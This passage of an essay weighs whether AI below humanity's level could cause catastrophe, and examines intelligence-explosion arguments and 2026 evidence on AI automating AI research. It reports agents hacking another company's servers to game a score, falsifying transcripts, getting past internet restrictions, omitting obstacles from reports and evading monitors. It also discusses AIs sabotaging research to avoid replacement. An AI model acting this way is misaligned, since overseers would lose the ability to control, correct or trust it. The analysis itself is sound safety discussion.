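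Results for computer-based tasks were very different. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices with the internet alone. The models often did better by themselves than the novices who used them. Together, the two studies suggest that major obstacles in 2025 included novices' lack of practical skill and their difficulty in using the models well. Better models wouldn't automatically give novices manual skill, but they might guide them better, and automated laboratories could reduce the need for that skill.

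### From serious harm to catastrophe

None of the cases so far came near a global catastrophe. There is no agreed threshold, but in 2008 Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković suggested that 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses would clearly count. The dollar figure is a thousand times the usual estimate of losses from the CrowdStrike failure. Serious harm can fall well short of this level and still kill many people or cost billions. Extinction is far more extreme than a global catastrophe, since even a disaster that killed 99.99% of people would leave about 800,000 alive.

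A virus can cause a global catastrophe without any intelligence. The World Health Organization estimates that the Covid-19 pandemic led to about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021. An AI far below Sukin's bar could contribute to a disaster on that scale if it helped somebody release a dangerous virus.

It could also set off something that people have already built. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided that it was a false alarm. The system was too simple to design a weapon, but its signal might have led to nuclear war. Petrov was able to stop the error only because the system left the decision to people.

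Extinction is harder to bring about, because the survivors of a first disaster have time to respond and a strong reason to cooperate. The closer an AI comes to killing everyone, the more of humanity's ability it has to overcome. An AI well below humanity's level would probably need something that kept killing without its help, such as a disease, and the disease would have to reach isolated islands and people who had taken precautions. Extinction caused by such an AI is therefore much less likely than a catastrophe, but still possible.

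### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control of their future without any attack. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that even incremental AI development could cause people to gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and government, and that this could lead to an existential catastrophe. That term includes permanent loss of control as well as extinction.

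These systems have served people partly because they needed people's work and cooperation. A government that depends on income tax, for example, has a reason to keep its workers healthy and educated. That reason would be weaker if machines did most of the work and a few AI companies paid most of the tax. Companies and governments that kept people in charge might also lose out to rivals that didn't, so each would be under pressure to hand more decisions to machines.

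The AI in this scenario only has to be good enough and cheap enough to replace one worker at a time. An employer deciding whether to replace an accountant compares the software with that accountant, not with all of humanity. Hundreds of millions of such decisions could leave people with little influence, even if their combined ability still exceeded any machine's.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes how job losses could lead to physical danger if people can no longer earn enough to meet their basic needs. It also describes a broader pattern in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until one critical event triggers a catastrophe. For instance, a country that could otherwise cope with a long power cut might fail to if people had already lost confidence in its banks and hospitals.

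People who lose their incomes are unlikely to accept it quietly. They can vote, strike and protest, and a government could tax AI companies and distribute the money. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that these scenarios assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. This assumption is doubtful because mass unemployment would leave people with less to spend at the companies paying for AI, and political unrest could disrupt development directly.

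But resistance works best while people still have something to withhold. A strike puts little pressure on an employer who has already replaced the workers. People would therefore need to object early, when few want to because the losses are small and the benefits are obvious. In this scenario, people could plausibly lose influence to systems less capable than humanity. It is a weaker argument for extinction, since it would probably take years and give people many opportunities to change course.

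### Whether people would notice in time

Humanity's ability to notice trouble, respond and recover is the best general reason to doubt that lesser systems could cause a catastrophe. The five failures described above give some idea of how quickly organisations notice:

| Case | Time from first unwanted action to the operator's discovery or correction |
|---|---|
| Knight Capital | 45 minutes |
| CrowdStrike | 78 minutes |
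| AISI's test | About 3 days |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 9 days |
| Anthropic's tests | About 3 months |

The two software failures were obvious because they broke things people were using or lost money every minute. The AI incidents took longer to find because nearly everything kept working. METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. When an agent can alter the record of its own actions, people have a harder time noticing that something is wrong.

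How much a delay matters depends on how the damage grows. Knight lost money at a fairly steady rate, so stopping the program in half the time would have saved about half the money. But if an attack doubles the number of infected computers every hour, one infected computer would lead to about a thousand after ten hours and a million after twenty, so a response after nine days would be far too late.

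People can also learn from failures they survive. CrowdStrike promised to send future updates to a few computers before the rest, and OpenAI paused some of its training. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot but warns that it might be the last. This could happen if later agents became better at hiding what they do, or if the next failure were too large to recover from. Learning from mistakes has worked well for aircraft and electricity, where no single accident could end the process, but it can't work for extinction.

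### Whether an AI that rewrites itself would stop or crash

Sukin also suggests that an AI unable to rewrite its program may be more harmful than one that can, because an AI that rewrites itself might drop its goals or crash. Menezes (2016), in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, makes a related argument about dropping goals in AIs that people have designed to maximise a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a score.

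Menezes's example is a puzzle with numbered tiles that slide around a grid. The program earns 100 points for putting the tiles in order and loses one point for each move. The shortest solution takes two moves, so the best possible score is 98. Menezes then gives the program the option to rewrite the scoring rule so that every arrangement earns an infinite score. No solution can beat that, so the program rewrites the rule and leaves the puzzle unsolved. He expects any designed superintelligence to do the same eventually and become inert, because by definition it could get around whatever protection people had put on its goal.

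Menezes concludes from this that better protection makes a designed superintelligence more dangerous, because it spends longer pursuing its original goal before finding a way to change that goal. It would also have more time to start artificial evolution, which would favour AIs that try to survive.

A well-known reply, which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out in 2008, is that an AI normally has a reason to preserve its goals, because changing them would make it less likely to achieve them. Whether it would change them depends on how it judges the change. Suppose that rewriting the rule in Menezes' puzzle takes one move, after which the program stops. Under the old rule, this earns −1, because the tiles are still out of order, while solving the puzzle earns 98. A program that judges its plans by its present rule will therefore solve the puzzle, and only one that judges each plan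 by the score it will end up with will rewrite the rule.

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is of the first kind, since it evaluates every rewrite by its current goal. Most parents would likewise refuse a pill that made them perfectly happy but indifferent to their children. Menezes assumes the second kind without showing that a superintelligence must be built that way.

A system that pursues only a high score can still cause harm. The agents that attacked Hugging Face got into another company's servers while trying to secure a passing score without doing the task as intended. If a system took control of its score and tried to keep it high for as long as possible, it might also have a reason to stop people from correcting it or switching it off. Menezes's program avoids this problem because it replaces its scoring rule with one that makes every outcome equally good, so it has no reason to stop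 them.

The argument also doesn't fit Sukin's distinction very well. If an AI's scoring rule is a table in its memory, the AI could change the rule by changing only data. A weakly self-modifying AI could then drop its goals, while a strongly self-modifying one might keep them.

Sukin is more convincing about crashes, since most careless changes to a working program break it. One of the rules that Lenat's Eurisko wrote earned a very high rating by attaching its name to other rules' discoveries, and the Darwin Gödel Machine has to discard agents that can no longer edit code. But a crash isn't always safe. Hospitals and airlines that depended on CrowdStrike's software were disrupted when it failed. A crash may also be temporary, because the operators can restart the system from an earlier copy.

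Even if self-rewriting AIs often broke down, they wouldn't necessarily do less harm on average than AIs that can't rewrite themselves. Suppose nine out of ten self-rewriting AIs stop without doing any damage, but the tenth does twenty times as much damage as an AI that can't rewrite itself. On average, the self-rewriting AIs would do twice as much damage. Sukin would be right in this example only if the tenth did less than ten times as much. Developers would also discard the versions that broke down and keep the ones that worked, so most of the AIs people used would be of the tenth kind.

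## What the argument changes about the risk from superintelligence

If Sukin were right, people could keep an AI below humanity's level by not letting it rewrite its program. How much safer this would make them depends on how a superintelligence might arise and do harm, and several of the best-known arguments for the danger do not involve an AI that rewrites itself.

### Good's explosion and Yudkowsky's seed AI

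In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design one better still. Good thought the result would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left people far behind.

Good's machine doesn't need to rewrite itself, because it designs another machine, as an engineer does. It also only has to outdo any individual person, so it could fall well short of Sukin's standard. Sukin's third premise would limit this first machine, because people wrote its program, but not the machine it designs. Almost all of Good's argument therefore holds even if Sukin is right about every program that people write. A defender could extend the premise to say that no program exceeds its author,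 human or machine. The explosion would then never start, but Samuel's checkers program is already a counterexample to the extended premise.

Yudkowsky's "seed AI", which people build to improve its own intelligence, including its architecture, is closer to what Sukin had in mind. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treats the explosion as a question about returns on investment and explains it with a number from nuclear physics. In a pile of uranium, *k* is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if *k* is below one and grows if *k* is above one. In the first working pile, in Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006, and the radiation doubled every two minutes until the physicists shut it down.

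For an AI, *k* would be the further improvement that each improvement leads to. Suppose people make an AI 10% better and *k* is 0.5. The better AI finds another 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, for a total of 20%. With a *k* of 0.9 the total is 100%, and with a *k* of one or more the improvement never stops. Yudkowsky describes three possible cases:

- **Fizzle (*k* below one).** Each gain in performance takes exponentially more work than the last, so reinvestment soon yields almost nothing.
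- **Combustion (*k* just above one).** AI progress resembles economic growth. No single AI contributes more than a tiny share of it, and people have some time to react.
- **Explosion (*k* well above one).** An AI improves quickly by rewriting its software, or by buying or stealing the use of far more computers.

So even an intelligence explosion could happen without any change to the AI's program. If Sukin were right, an AI that acquired a thousand times as much hardware would still have less problem-solving power than all of humanity, but nobody has given a reason why extra hardware should stop helping before the AI reaches that level.

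### Harmful goals without self-improvement

Joseph Carlsmith, who also made the estimates of the brain's computing power, set out a different argument in a 2021 report on power-seeking AI. It concerns systems that outperform the best people at important tasks such as science, hacking or persuasion, and that make plans based on a good understanding of the world. He gave each step a probability, assuming that the earlier steps hold:

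1. By 2070, people will be able to build such systems at an affordable price (65%).
2. They will have strong incentives to do so (80%).
3. Systems that avoid seeking power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than ones that only look good enough to use (40%).
4. Some of the systems people use will seek power and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage (65%).
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
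6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplied together, these come to about 5%. He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

None of the six steps requires an AI to change its program. Sukin's claim mainly affects the fifth, because an AI weaker than humanity would find it harder to disempower everyone. If the claim lowered the probability of that step from 40% to 10%, the total probability would fall from about 5% to a little over 1%. Some risk would remain because a weaker AI could still control people who can't coordinate, just as a dictator with a loyal army can control a country whose citizens have far more ability between them.

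| Argument | Must an AI rewrite its program? | What remains if Sukin is right |
|---|---|---|
| Good's explosion | No, it can design a successor | Nearly everything, since machines write the later programs |
| Yudkowsky's seed AI | Usually, though extra hardware is another route | The danger from AIs that people allow to rewrite themselves |
| Carlsmith's power-seeking | No | Most of it, with a less likely fifth step |
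| Misuse, accidents and gradual disempowerment | No | Everything |

### Benthall on self-modification and prediction

The explosion also has critics who don't care who wrote the program. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, argues that an AI can't improve its predictions very much by modifying itself, even if it is free to change everything. He begins with a model from Bostrom's book, in which intelligence, *I*, grows at the rate

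d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*

Here *O* is the effort put into improving the system, and *R* is "recalcitrance", the system's resistance to improvement. If the AI does this work itself, *O* rises with *I*, and intelligence grows exponentially if *R* stays constant. But Benthall points out that *R* may also rise, because a system will probably find the easy improvements first.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Intelligence starts at 1, and *O* always equals *I*:

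| Recalcitrance | Intelligence after 100 months |
|---|---|
| Constant at 10 | About 22,000 |
| 10 times the square root of *I* | 36 |
| 10 times *I* | 11 |

To find out how recalcitrant intelligence really is, Benthall looks at prediction, which he considers an essential part of it. He models a predictor with Bayes' rule:

P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H) / P(D)

The prior, P(H), is the probability of a hypothesis before the predictor sees the data. P(D|H) is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true, P(D) is the overall probability of the data, and P(H|D) is the updated probability of the hypothesis. Suppose 1% of patients have a disease, and a test flags 90% of those who have it and 9% of those who don't. After a positive result, the probability of disease is 0.009/(0.009 + 0.0891), or about 9%. A cleverer program can't improve on that answer with the same information. A second positive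 result raises the probability to about 50% if the two tests' errors are independent.

Benthall considers four ways such a predictor might improve. It can calculate more accurately until its calculations are exact, and faster until it reaches the limit of its hardware. It can't sensibly improve its prior by itself, since the prior is by definition whatever it believes before it sees any data. It can also collect more data, which has no obvious limit but requires interacting with the outside world. He concludes that an AI would mainly need more hardware and data to improve, and that rewriting its algorithms wouldn't produce an intelligence explosion.

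If so, being able to rewrite its own program gives an AI little advantage, and Sukin's distinction matters less than he thought. An AI with a fixed program can also collect data and run on faster computers.

Readers raised good objections when Benthall posted *Don't Fear the Reaper* on a forum. One accused him of confusing the claim that self-improvement must stop somewhere with the claim that it won't happen. A limit on self-improvement doesn't protect people if it is far above human ability. AlphaZero, for instance, could never play better than perfectly, but it still had plenty of room to surpass human players.

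Another reader observed that if reasoning were just Bayes' rule, people would differ only in speed and in what they had seen. Much of the skill lies in finding good approximations when data and memory are limited. In the medical example, somebody had to think of the disease before anyone could calculate its probability. The same reader noted that Benthall's argument requires recalcitrance to rise at least in proportion to intelligence around the levels that matter, and that he gives little support for this. In the table above, growth still speeds up when recalcitrance rises with the square root of intelligence. The reader also thought an AI on the internet would have far more data than it could process.

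I think these replies show that the paper is not the refutation its title says it is, but they don't defeat its point about the model, that we shouldn't assume recalcitrance stays constant. Benthall himself writes that his argument is not decisive.

### Salib on whether an AI would want to improve itself

An AI that could improve itself might also choose not to. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2024) argues that a more capable successor threatens the AI that makes it for the same reasons that advanced AI threatens people. The successor may have different goals, and it would be better at pursuing them.

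The law professor gives the example of an AI trained to make paper clips. It earned its rewards in training by bending metal, so it came to value bending metal rather than paper clips. If it trains a successor with the same reward, the successor may discover that casting clips in moulds is quicker and come to value casting. The successor would be an improvement by the measure people specified, but it would compete with the original AI for metal.

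Researchers have seen real systems learn the wrong goal in this way. Salib cites one that earned rewards for opening chests, using up one key for each. In training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good plan. When the researchers supplied twice as many keys as chests, the system still collected all the keys before opening the last chest. Copying the reward therefore doesn't guarantee that a successor will have the same goals. Even an exact copy could become a competitor if its goal were to maximise the amount of metal it bends itself.

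Whether an AI would hold back depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: recognising this danger, improving itself, and giving a successor its own goals. Salib thinks they will probably arrive in that order, because each is harder than the last. Most people can understand the danger, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has yet worked out how to control an AI's goals reliably. An AI of roughly human ability would then wait until it could improve itself safely. He predicts that AI ability will plateau at about that level, at least if the AIs have any influence over it.

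The opposite view is more common. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that AIs that can improve themselves probably will, because greater intelligence helps with almost any aim. This is true if the improved AI keeps the aim, which Salib doubts. Some readers objected that an AI that edits itself creates no rival because it remains the same AI. Salib, posting as petersalib, replied that the edited AI might have new goals and would want to keep them.

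Salib's argument is strongest for an AI that is safe as long as it does nothing. But he notes that developers tend to stop running old models once they have better ones. Suppose an AI expects people to replace it within six months with a model that doesn't share its goals. If it had a 30% chance of producing a successor that shared them, building one would be better than waiting. The AI would hold back from building a successor only if it could stop people from replacing it. Salib suggests that AIs might sabotage human research by corrupting data or adding bugs to code, so this restraint would not be very reassuring.

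Salib also concedes that people might build a dangerous superintelligence without any help from AI. This point matters most here because an AI's reluctance to improve itself protects people only if it also stops them from building more capable models.

### An AI and its developers as one system

AI companies release a model, use it for some months, and then replace its weights and much of its software with a new version. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" in self-improvement refers to. For the AI of 2026, the best answer is a whole company, including its staff, models and computers. The company keeps rewriting its programs, even if no model in it can rewrite its own.

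Even if no AI can exceed its makers, a series of AIs could exceed humanity, because each version can help to write the next. Suppose humanity without AI has a problem-solving ability of 100, and a strict form of Sukin's premise holds, so that no program can exceed the combined ability of everyone and everything that helped to write it. The first AI reaches 60. If abilities simply add up, which is only roughly true, people and the first AI together have 160. The next AI they write could then reach 150, far above humanity alone, without breaking the rule.

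The series might stall anyway, if ideas ran out or computers became too expensive. But that would be a limit on AI research in general, so it would apply just as much to an AI that rewrote itself.

Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, warning that each version of Claude, the company's AI model, might one day build the next with no human involvement. If that happened, Sukin's premise would no longer apply.

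### How much of the work people still do

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from low single digits in February 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* adds that its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. But these figures don't measure who had the ideas or how much progress the code produced.

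Anthropic later tried to measure the research itself, and reported in September that Claude, under human supervision, "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. It used its own models to make the ratings. Both figures come from Anthropic, and Fortune (2026) notes that the company published the first one while preparing to sell shares to the public, which gives it a reason to sound impressive.

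Other findings that September were more cautious. Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress, and Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the feedback loops in AI research were not yet self-sustaining, which in Yudkowsky's terms means *k* was still below one.

METR later spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's confidential research and unreleased models and interviewing people about the work. According to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*, it found that the abilities of Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training hadn't caused the acceleration. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, though it called that share uncertain. On these figures, Anthropic would have progressed only about 1.2 times as fast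 as before without AI's help. METR also concluded that AI could not yet make very significant contributions to the essential stages of training entirely by itself.

This is better evidence than Anthropic's own figures, but it isn't fully independent. Salvaggio points out that Anthropic commissioned the assessment and redacted what METR considered its most useful evidence. METR does challenge the company's conclusions, though. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support its claim that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low.

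A near-doubling of the pace doesn't prove that the loop can sustain itself. In the earlier example with a *k* of 0.5, every 10% improvement by people led to a total improvement of 20%. AI doubled the effect of their work, but progress would still have died out without them.

OpenAI's figures suggest where people still matter. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) summarises a company report from 18 November on how often its agents completed research tasks without help:

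| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI warned that some of the gain may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate. Agents also completed 79% of the jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

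The report also covered where ideas came from. The researchers responsible for the main stage of training GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, some of them had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, and one said his main idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on later stages of training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. Some complained that agents lacked "research taste", but one had no confidence that people would stay ahead at producing ideas for long.

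The academic evidence is more modest. Wen's survey of the field, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), finds that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at making further ones. Existing studies don't show that such improvement is unrestricted or that it reliably speeds up.

Sukin's phrase "the program humans wrote" only loosely describes the systems of late 2026. People choose the goals and still supply most of the important ideas, but AI writes most of the code at one leading company and is beginning to contribute ideas at another.

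### Whether to forbid self-rewriting

A rule against self-rewriting is appealing because it is easy to state and, if Sukin were right, would guarantee that no AI ever exceeded humanity's problem-solving power. But it is hard to decide what counts as self-rewriting.

A ban on changing program code would stop systems like the Darwin Gödel Machine, but it would not stop a model from editing its own weights. In November 2026 Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues announced that a freely available model had done this, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026). They gave the 27-billion-weight model practice math problems and a Python workspace, with the training tools switched off. It could test each edit by running itself up to 20 times. Its best edit raised its score on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%.

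The result is small, and nobody has yet repeated it independently. Five of the eight sessions that the researchers reported in full ended with the model withdrawing its edit. Each session also started from the original weights, so the gains didn't build on one another. But a ban that covered only program code would permit even a much larger improvement of this kind.

The rule could also cover weights, but an AI might still store new routines as notes in its memory. Even a ban on every kind of self-modification would leave open the main route to more capable AI, in which a model helps people build its successor. The rule would have to restrict AI's role in AI research to block that route.

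Company safety rules already focus on how much AI could speed up AI research. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous abilities, sets a "High" threshold for self-improvement. A model reaches it by helping researchers as much as a capable mid-career engineer assisting each of them would have in 2024. The "Critical" threshold is full automation of AI research, or a sustained fivefold acceleration. The 2024 version of Anthropic's policy had a threshold for AI that could fit two years of progress into one. None of these thresholds depends on whether a model edits its own program.

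Thresholds like these don't stop development. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released to the public that meets its High threshold. In an internal survey, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred the company's latest internal model to help from a mid-career engineer using a 2024 model. Before using GPT-6.2 Astra more widely in its own work, OpenAI improved the isolation of its research systems and built Control Room, which monitors models and can stop them.

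The pauses of 2026 went further, but they were temporary and mostly followed accidents. In August, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. In September, after an agent got around its internet restrictions, OpenAI paused other training and tool use for its most capable models. Anthropic had called in June for a way to verify a worldwide pause. "We Must Pace the Frontier", a September essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the speed of progress, and international cooperation. Such measures would limit how fast AI improves, whether people or AI systems do the work.

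There is still a good case for a narrow rule that a person must approve every lasting change to a model. If a model can change itself overnight, people may test it on Monday and be using a different version on Tuesday. The rule would keep the version in use the same as the one tested, and would leave an earlier copy to go back to. Fan and colleagues themselves want a person to approve each model that an AI makes by editing itself.

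But approval protects us only to the extent that the approver understands the change. A programmer can read a change to code, whereas a change to millions of weights looks like a long list of numbers. Banning only code changes could even make things worse by pushing developers towards changes that are harder to inspect. People also struggle to keep up with code when AI writes most of it, and the AI may not report its work accurately. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing their work. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

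The rule would also be hard to enforce. An AI can edit a file without anyone outside the company knowing, and a company that obeyed the rule might fall behind one that secretly didn't. Large data centres are much harder to hide. Benthall suggested that regulators who control computing hardware and data storage may matter more to AI's future than the people who design algorithms, and this part of his paper has held up well. One of his readers objected that such controls would also burden ordinary businesses and couldn't bind other countries. Limiting only the largest training runs would avoid much of the burden on ordinary businesses, but the limits still couldn't bind other countries.

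The greatest danger of a rule against self-rewriting is that people might trust it too much. A company could follow the rule fully, assume that its AI must be weaker than humanity, and relax its other precautions. The rule makes more sense as a way to track changes, alongside tests of what each new version can do and limits on how quickly companies replace each version.
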